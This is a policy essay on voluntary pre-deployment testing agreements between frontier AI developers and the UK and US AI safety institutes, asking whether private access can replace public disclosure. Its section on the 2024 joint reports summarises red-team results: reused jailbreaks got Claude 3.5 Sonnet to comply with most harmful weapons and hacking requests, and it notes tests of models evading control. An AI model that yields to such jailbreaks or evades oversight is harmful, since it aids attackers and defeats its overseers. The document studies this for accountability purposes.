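# Pre-deployment model access agreements with AI safety institutes as a substitute for public disclosure

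## What the testing agreements are and what it means to replace public disclosure

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model's dangerous capabilities, and the protections around them, before the developer releases the model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do most of this work themselves. Since 2024 the leading ones have also let two government bodies test new models: the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (the UK institute) and a centre inside the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice (the US institute). They do this under voluntary access agreements, whose terms remain mostly unpublished.

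A company that gives an institute access to its model lets an outside body learn about the model's risks, but it may tell the public much less. The institute then stands in for the public as the recipient of knowledge about how the model could cause serious harm, how likely that is, and how well the company has guarded against it. This raises the question of whether an institute can fill that role when it cannot demand a model, stop a release or insist on publication.

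### The two institutes

The British government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and made it permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The paper also states that the institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions, and will not declare any system safe. Access was voluntary from the start. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government planned to seek the same for the institute.

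In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the team dealt with serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that free speech and what counts as bias were matters for others. Kyle presented this as what the institute had always done, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for its early tests. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up that department, and responsibility for the institute passes to the Cabinet Office under the latter's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

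None of this brought statutory powers to demand access, require changes, block a release or impose a penalty. Parliamentarians have asked for such powers. Clark (2025), answering a question in July 2025, said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a peer who wanted a power to delay or prevent launches got much the same answer in June 2026. By August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was defending the voluntary system while declining to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation would change that. The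 same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a system built on goodwill cannot ensure that companies share their models early, report incidents, or act when they and the government differ over whether a model is safe.

The American body also dates from 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI created it as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, MeriTalk reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. A week earlier, he had told an awards audience about a place to go to ask whether a model is safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now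 Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "we're not going to regulate it".

The institute's third name came in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "super intelligence". Two weeks later the press was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its place in government may be shifting too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, and that three of the centre's senior staff are now due to move to the White House. If that is right, the testers' findings can reach the president's own staff through few intermediaries.

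After the renaming, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists nearly the same tasks as in June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign systems. It is also industry's main contact in the federal government, and it represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls burdensome regulation by foreign governments. None of these tasks involves giving a company an order or imposing a penalty.

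### What a test examines

The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes its tests as covering cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Four of these areas recur in the history of the agreements.

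Cyber tests are meant to measure how much a model adds to what an attacker can do. Testers might give the model software to search for flaws, or a practice network to break into, and record how far it gets and how much human help it needs. Textbooks already contain a great deal of dangerous science, so in biology and chemistry testers need to measure whether the model makes a harmful project meaningfully easier for a person who would otherwise have failed.

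Autonomy tests examine what a model can do when acting on its own. The UK institute's research questions include how capable AI systems are at conducting AI research, copying themselves and evading attempts to control them. The tests address the worry about loss of control, in which operators can no longer correct a system, whether or not anybody meant harm.

Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers attack them, with automated tools or by hand, and may examine a single component closely. Their findings mean little without information about what the model can do. A filter failure that is a defect in a model with no useful knowledge of pathogens could be an emergency in a model with expert knowledge.

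Good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones. Extracting a dangerous answer shows that extraction is possible, but testers who fail to extract one may only have needed more time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged from the outset that tests might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or assure anyone that safeguards work, and the research problems it listed included evaluators' tendency to underestimate systems.

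How much a test can reveal depends on the access the developer gives. At the most limited level, testers use the model as a customer would, with every filter running. This shows what an ordinary user could get, but a low score is ambiguous because the model may lack the ability or the filters may have blocked its answers. Switching the filters off removes the ambiguity. In July 2026 the UK institute ran cyber tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' cyber filters disabled, to measure maximum capability. eWeek pointed out that the results do not transfer directly to normal customer use.

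Deeper access lets testers change the model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, to see what abilities emerge or whether its safety training fails. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers guard these closely because anyone who has them can run the model without the company. Information is a separate kind of access. Testers who have the developer's own results and can question the staff who built the filters know where to look for weaknesses. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, as well as access to models before release.

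Whatever kind of access testers have, the value of their findings also depends on how much time they get and which version of the model they test. A week with the weights may yield less than two months with an ordinary interface. If the developer keeps training the model after testing ends, the findings apply to an earlier version than the one released.

The institute does not publish everything about its methods. In February 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) reported that details would stay confidential to prevent manipulation, and that the institute would publish selected results but withhold proprietary or security-sensitive material. This is partly because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them. But the public then has to take on trust the quality of the tests and any results the institute withholds.

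### The Seoul clause

The clearest written basis for letting a government learn what the public does not is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and others had joined by February 2025. In the first six of its eight clauses, the companies undertake to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, keep below those thresholds, and assign responsibility for this work within the firm, while Clause VII covers who is told about it.

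Publication is the rule. Signatories "will" provide public transparency on how they carry out the first six clauses, with two exceptions.

They may hold back information if publishing it "would increase risk". The obvious case is a working method, such as the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. A finding, such as that testers broke a filter within a day, gives an attacker some encouragement but no instructions. Publishing it may still raise the risk slightly, which could be enough to withhold it because the clause sets no minimum increase.

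The other exception covers publication that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company therefore can't rely on commercial sensitivity alone and has to weigh it against the benefit to society. A description of how it trains its models might well qualify. A poor safety result is harder to classify, because publishing it could reduce the company's sales but would also give outsiders information they want. The text doesn't define "sensitive" or name an independent judge, so the company weighs its own loss against everyone else's gain. It is also unclear from the grammar whether "disproportionate" applies to the exception for risk. If it doesn't, a company can withhold information whenever publishing it would increase risk, however slightly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*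 interpreted the clause at the time as a limit on the promise of transparency.

The next sentence introduces private sharing as a substitute for publication. Where a company cannot publish the details, it "should still share" them with trusted actors, including its home government or an appointed body, "as appropriate". "Should" is weaker than the earlier "will", and "as appropriate" weakens the commitment further. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is the United States. The UK institute can receive their information only as another trusted actor, a category that the signatories left open.

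Read strictly, the clause allows companies to share information privately instead of publishing it only when the information already falls under an exception, so a company that could safely publish a result may not withhold it just because it has shown it to an institute. In a separate passage that has no exceptions, the signatories also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. Under clause VIII, they are to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company could involve none of them but would have to say so.

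Six months before Seoul, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the institute could play a somewhat different role, that of a "trusted intermediary", because competition law and worries about intellectual property kept companies from sharing information with one another. Unlike a stand-in, which may keep what it learns to itself, an intermediary passes it on to whoever needs it.

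### What people use knowledge of a risk for

People exposed to a risk can use knowledge of it in at least three ways, and what they need to learn, and when, depends on the use.

Organizations at risk from a model can protect themselves if they are warned. A hospital that learns a model can find flaws in old software can update its systems or disconnect them. It needs practical information early, but it can often do without other details, and the name of the model may matter less than the kind of attack. Governments can help provide this information. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that, after the UK institute had tested two Anthropic models, the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on precautions. Such a warning can reach people who never see the test result.

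They can also decide whether to accept the risk, or object to it, by voting, campaigning, lobbying a legislator or refusing to buy. For that they need less technical detail and more context, such as how serious the danger is, who benefits and what the alternatives were, and they need it while the decision is still open. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. But Parliament can only hold ministers to account for what it knows about, and the government has informed it unevenly. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test. By July he had told Parliament that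 the institute did have early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The remaining use is to hold the developer to account by comparing what it knew with what it said and did. Journalists, investors, courts and injured customers all do this, mostly after the event, so they need speed less than a lasting record that they can link to a particular product. A named result, which is a published finding that identifies the model, provides that record. Policymakers may learn a good deal about the direction of the technology from a pooled result, which merges several models or withholds their names, but a claimant may be unable to use it as evidence about a particular product.

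An institute that receives information in place of the public can replace public disclosure only for the uses it can serve, and it might serve one very well but fail at another. An institute that promptly warns hospitals helps protect them, but if it keeps the underlying finding to itself, the warning leaves voters no better able to object. Theories of representation and accountability differ on when one body may act for another, but applying any of them requires first knowing which uses the institute serves.

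### Five questions for each case

The words "a government institute tested the model before release" fit very different events. Five questions separate them.

1. **Who was told?** A finding may stop with a few testers, or go on to ministers, intelligence agencies, allied governments or the operators of power grids.
2. **With what access?** A result obtained with filters running answers a different question from one obtained without them, and either may concern an earlier version of the model.
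3. **How long before release?** The developer needs time to repair a fault, and everyone else needs time to prepare for it.
4. **What became public?** The possibilities run from a full report by the testers, through a paragraph in the company's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks), to nothing.
5. **What could the recipient do?** It might repeat the test, advise the company, warn others, pass the finding to a body that has legal powers, or publish over the company's objection.

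In a hypothetical case, a company called Northgate gives an institute nine days to test its new model, including three with the biology filter switched off. The testers find that the model can guide a novice past a difficult laboratory step, and that a patient user can defeat the filter. They tell Northgate and brief one minister. Northgate repairs part of the filter and releases the model four days after the tests end. The system card's only mention of the testing is a sentence thanking government partners for their feedback.

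In this case, the company, the institute and a minister knew the test result, while the public learned only that a test had taken place. The institute had good access for three days and ordinary access for six. Northgate had four days to repair the filter, and nobody retested it afterwards. The institute could advise Northgate and brief the minister, but it could not delay the release. Whether it could have published the finding itself depends on an agreement that no outsider has read.

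## The agreements: who signed, on what terms, and what stayed secret

The first promises of early access came in speeches. At London Tech Week in June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give UK researchers early access to their new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he announced a larger agreement between governments and companies to test new models before release, with the UK institute as a tester. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted at the time that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

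It was also unclear who had agreed to what. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that four companies (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) had committed to give the UK institute their latest models before release. Sunak's list was longer and included Meta, but he spoke of companies agreeing to "deepen" the access they already gave the government's Taskforce, which does not necessarily mean access before release. Neither the government nor the companies published a text that would settle the difference.

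### The 2024 dispute and the first British test

In April 2024, within six months of the Bletchley commitments, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the UK institute test them. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute access beforehand. The AI Safety Newsletter concluded that the commitments had fallen through, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given the institute access before a release.

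Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he also told Politico that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the number of potential testers, saying that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

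Clegg had a point about the burden on developers, since one that admitted every interested government would have to secure its unreleased model in dozens of places. But if only the home government tests a model, people in other countries depend on a foreign body to find dangers and share what it finds. It is impossible to say whether Meta was also breaking a promise without knowing what it had promised.

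On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a public model and exchange information. According to the UK government's summary of its key elements, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the exchange of information must be "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". So if a company's contract with one institute restricts what that institute may share, the restriction also applies to sharing with the other institute.

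The exchange worked at least once that summer. Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, two months after Clark's remark. According to an Anthropic post quoted by MeriTalk, the institute completed its tests and sent the results to its American counterpart under the April memorandum. In the quoted passage, Anthropic did not disclose the results.

### The American memoranda of August 2024

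On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced its first formal agreements, separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. Access after release is useful because users find abilities that testers missed and companies keep changing their products.

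The memoranda also covered joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In its announcement, NIST did not commit to telling the public what the tests found, although the two institutes published two joint reports later that year.

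None of this had legal force. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the agreements with SB-1047, a California AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which would have penalized violations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement, writing that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level, which TechRepublic read as a dig at the California bill. A company that withheld its next model from the US institute would at worst have broken its word, and because the text was secret, outsiders might not have known that it had.

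A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency would not release the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*). Three months earlier, in Seoul, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society. NIST had made no such commitment, and the spokesperson's reported answer did not weigh the two. Some parts of a testing agreement could plausibly be sensitive, such as release schedules or how a model's weights are protected, but a competitor would seem to gain little from learning which side decides whether to publish a result. If anyone has since obtained the texts, the release has drawn little notice.

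### What Britain published

The British government has published memoranda with AI companies, so at least the existence and general aims of a partnership can be public. But the memoranda contain very little about testing.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI in public services, science and the economy. The technology secretary and Anthropic's chief executive signed it in February 2025. Only one clause deals with the UK institute. Under it, the two sides will continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and work together to reduce those risks, through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute. The clause has no timetable, no list of models and no rule on publication. OpenAI signed its own memorandum with the government that July, which the government also published.

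The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) goes somewhat further. It runs for 36 months, and in it Google DeepMind agrees to give the UK institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The two sides will also share technical information about the capabilities and real-world effects of frontier models, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. But the memorandum does not define "priority", so the institute could get access before other outside testers but after the model's public release.

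Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing, and 60 British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, an article in TIME, established that the UK institute had not had the model before release. Google DeepMind replied that it had shared the model with the institute. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which announced a separate research agreement in December 2025, said that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Both statements can be true if the institute received the model after its release. But a reader who took "tested by the institute" to mean "tested before release" would have been wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's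 most important models. British access came into doubt again in 2026.

The research agreement covers joint publications and access to proprietary models, data and ideas. The research topics are how to monitor a model's written reasoning and the emotional, social and economic effects of AI. This research is useful, but a joint paper on monitoring does not replace a finding about a particular model that is about to go on sale.

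The Anthropic and Google DeepMind memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Both apply "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for unpublished contracts. This wording and the reference to contracts in the UK–US summary suggest that any detailed written terms for testing are in other documents. The UK institute (UK AISI) has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI have at times given the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which the companies are unlikely to have shared without confidentiality rules.

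Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, which promises the testers access, the company will also explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The two sides state that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for contracts. This protects Google's rivals, but it does less to address doubts about how freely a department would publicise bad news about a supplier it hopes to use in schools.

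### The agreements of May 2026

The US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST later removed the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its website, but it remains one of the more informative accounts of how the American tests work.

By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement does not name the models or specify how many evaluations used these versions.

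The number of people who learn the results had also grown. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which makes sense for some questions. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester may need to compare its answers with secret information, and few people outside government can do that. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that such testing depends on expertise that only these institutes and the agencies they work with possess. If so, an institute can learn things about a model that public disclosure by the company would not have revealed. But secrecy rules may then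 cover the findings as well as the methods.

The purposes of the agreements had also changed. In 2024 the US institute had presented its memoranda as work on safety, in close collaboration with the British. The 2026 agreements were meant to support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities and international competition. NIST's announcement does not mention the UK institute. Microsoft, however, signed with both institutes at the same time, and UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes testing of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

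NIST said the institute had renegotiated the earlier American partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Because the original memoranda were secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the renegotiation widened the institute's access, narrowed its freedom to publish, or mostly changed the language. Agreements without legal force also depend heavily on who runs them, and the institute's director, Chris Fall, had recently replaced Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

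### A framework the White House kept private

On 2 June, four weeks after the May announcement, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a common framework for these reviews within 60 days. Companies could offer the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. Most news accounts place this period before the model's public release, but *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) places it before the model's handover to "trusted partners", a group of outside organisations that would also get it early.

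The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. It was supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure for when the government has a company's model, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Those are many of the terms missing from the public record of the earlier agreements. The order classified the method for assessing models' cyber abilities and the threshold at which a model counts as covered, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

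The known details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with the companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of these details. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither of the last two conditions was clearly defined. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of government will review it. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company may have to limit its own employees' access.

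Testing a nearly finished model has the advantage that the findings apply to roughly what the public will get. But testers see the model late, when the company has a launch date and the least time to fix problems. If the company has already been using the model internally for months, it has also taken some of the risk before the review starts. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use.

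The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdens on business, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer the large companies' "government-approved" models.

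Keeping the threshold from the public does not stop developers from gaming it, because officials may share it with them "as appropriate". The risk of gaming is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, but the argument supports keeping it from developers. Withholding it from the public may still prevent foreign rivals from learning what the American government can measure.

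### Who remains outside

In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and the administration was pressing it by email to submit its models, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc relays. Meta had released its Muse Spark model that April. In 2024, Clegg had named the US institute as Meta's main relationship in this field. A Meta spokesperson said the company was working through the details and hoped "to be able to sign an agreement soon", Herald Business reported.

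Meta attended the August meeting at the White House, and on 29 September it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. The accord is not a testing agreement, and Meta does not appear to have announced one since.

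The public list in Britain is shorter, with only the three companies that the AI minister named to Parliament in July 2026 and Microsoft, which signed its partnership in May. No comparable British agreement with Meta or xAI is publicly known. Neither country has disclosed an agreement with a leading Chinese developer, and no such developer has disclosed one either, but many of them publish their models' weights, so the US institute can test those models after release without an agreement. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the institute's recent work.

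### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders still cannot answer some basic questions about how any of these agreements works, even with the announcements, the published memoranda and the leaks.

The agreements differ on which models a company must hand over. The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models", the Google DeepMind memorandum covers "frontier models", and the 2026 framework has a classified threshold. None of the public wording settles whether the agreements cover upgrades to existing models or more powerful models that a company keeps for its own staff. If the developer decides which models are major, it can leave one out without breaking the agreement.

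How long the institutes get to test a model is almost as unclear. The 30 days in the American framework are a maximum, and no public text sets a minimum, so a company could presumably offer three days and still comply. Companies also have no public obligation to give the testers a version with its safeguards removed, or to let them test again after fixing a problem.

An institute standing in for the public needs clear terms on publication most of all, but the public record has the least detail on them. Google DeepMind and the UK institute plan joint research papers, and Microsoft promises to share what it learns, but neither commitment entitles an institute to publish an unwelcome result about a named product. What the parties have disclosed is consistent with an institute being free to publish whatever it likes or needing the developer's consent for every sentence.

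A developer might be entitled to remove trade secrets from a report, or to see a draft and ask for changes. Such a request can work much like a veto if the institute needs the company's goodwill for its next test. Others could also hold a veto. An intelligence agency that contributed to a classified test might be able to keep the result classified, and ministers might intervene. Without the text of the agreements, a reader who finds no published report cannot tell whether the testers found nothing, chose not to publish, or wanted to publish and were overruled.

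The American announcements refer to feedback and "voluntary product improvements", and the British memoranda to working together on risks. The public wording does not require anyone to fix a fault, delay a release or issue a warning after an adverse finding. The 2026 executive order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, yet in the same month the US government put two Anthropic models under export controls. Forlini says this effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may therefore be giving evidence to a government that can act on it by means outside the agreement.

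## The two joint test reports of November and December 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes published two joint reports, which remain their fullest public accounts of pre-deployment testing from this period. On 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then known, released results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 18 December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) released results for OpenAI's o1. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes had never before shared the results of parallel pre-deployment tests.

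Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared methods and interpretations, so "joint" is a slightly generous description. Both reports name the model, describe the tasks and print the scores. As far as outsiders can tell, no access agreement required any of this.

### How the institutes tested

Neither report gives the dates or length of testing. The institutes mention only a "limited period of access" before release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published two days after the upgraded Sonnet, gives a rough idea of the pace. Under the pilot scheme it describes, a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and a deep examination with expert attackers or human volunteers can take several weeks.

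The UK testers used the models by connecting to the companies' computers. The British government had first asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The companies agreed to keep no logs of the testing so that developers could not learn the test questions. The testers also kept classified information out of their questions.

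For many tasks the institutes turned the model into an agent, letting it act on a computer through software tools. A program sent the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it on an isolated machine and added the output to the record. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff had tuned this set-up on practice tasks beforehand.

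Both reports cover biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. The Sonnet report also covers safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June 2024 version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The main scores outside biology and safeguards follow, with one standard error where the institutes reported it.

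| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber puzzles, average single attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| UK cyber puzzles, non-expert level, best of ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber puzzles, apprentice level, best of ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine-learning tasks (0% = starting solution, 100% = best human result) | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
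| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The standard error mainly shows how much a score might have changed if the testers had picked different tasks of the same kind. Most of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. The US institute found no statistically significant difference between the two versions of Sonnet on the machine-learning tasks, although their averages were eleven points apart.

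The clearest new ability o1 showed was in cryptography. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from professional-level hacking competitions. Given ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved every puzzle that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them did. Neither o1 nor Sonnet solved any of the 16 puzzles that no human team had solved within 75 minutes.

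Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts of these o1 tests. They gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were and how the model might perform in real work "of concern". The report omits those opinions, though they might have interested readers more than the scores.

### The biology results

The US institute tested both models with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. It used five of the eight question sets, on subjects such as DNA sequences, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on three of the sets, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. o1 also matched experts on tables. It reached expert level on planning DNA cloning only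 when the testers ran each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

The testers also changed some of the sequence questions from multiple-choice to open-ended, and o1's scores generally fell. Many of its wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379. A strict grader marks these as failures, though the difference might not matter to someone working in a laboratory.

None of these tests measured whether a model helps anyone make a weapon. The US institute tested general research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. It wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

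The UK institute also tested biology, but both reports state that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", without giving a reason. TIME reported that the institute's testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, on the theory that a model able to plan advanced experiments with the harmless ones could also plan them with the dangerous ones. That sounds closer to the real danger than LAB-Bench, so the public received the more general of the two sets of results in the field where a misused model might do the most harm.

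### What "36%" means

The UK institute reported that the upgraded Sonnet had a 36% success rate on cyber tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. This does not mean that the model had a 36% chance of breaking into a computer system.

In each task, the testers had hidden a short string of text, called a flag, in a small computer system. The model might get only an address and a request to find the flag. To reach it, the model had to find and exploit a weakness, for example by escaping from a restricted part of the system. Expert reviewers had rated the difficulty of each task in advance.

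The model had ten attempts at each of the 14 apprentice-level puzzles. The institute counted a puzzle as solved if at least one attempt found the flag. Sonnet solved five puzzles (36%) and its predecessor solved four (29%), so the reported improvement is a single puzzle. By the formula the institutes give, the standard error on Sonnet's score is about 13 percentage points.

Taking the best of ten attempts is reasonable if an attacker can tell when an attack has worked and can try again without consequences. Against a live company network, nine failures might set off an alarm. The puzzles had no defenders, and the model started with the information that a flag existed. Real attackers have to choose a target and stay hidden, and they often start by deceiving an employee. The institute did not test Sonnet on deceiving people, writing malicious software or knowledge of critical infrastructure.

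The score could also understate the danger, because a person can help the model when it gets stuck. The UK testers tried this on three puzzles that Sonnet had failed alone. In one, it repeatedly found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the one that mattered, even with hints. In another, the testers gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. The few paragraphs describing these trials are probably a better guide than the percentage to what Sonnet could do for a real attacker in 2024.

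### Sonnet's safeguards

The safeguard tests revealed the clearest problems. US AISI and UK AISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to try to get Sonnet to answer harmful requests. They used mostly known techniques, with little or no adaptation to the new model.

The UK institute had developed an attack against the June version of Sonnet. The same attack, unchanged, got the upgraded version to comply with 78% of a set of requests about crime, hacking, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and with 98% when each request was tried five times. The attack didn't make the model noticeably less capable, since its score on a set of difficult science questions hardly changed. When Sonnet was acting as an agent, a simple attack template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

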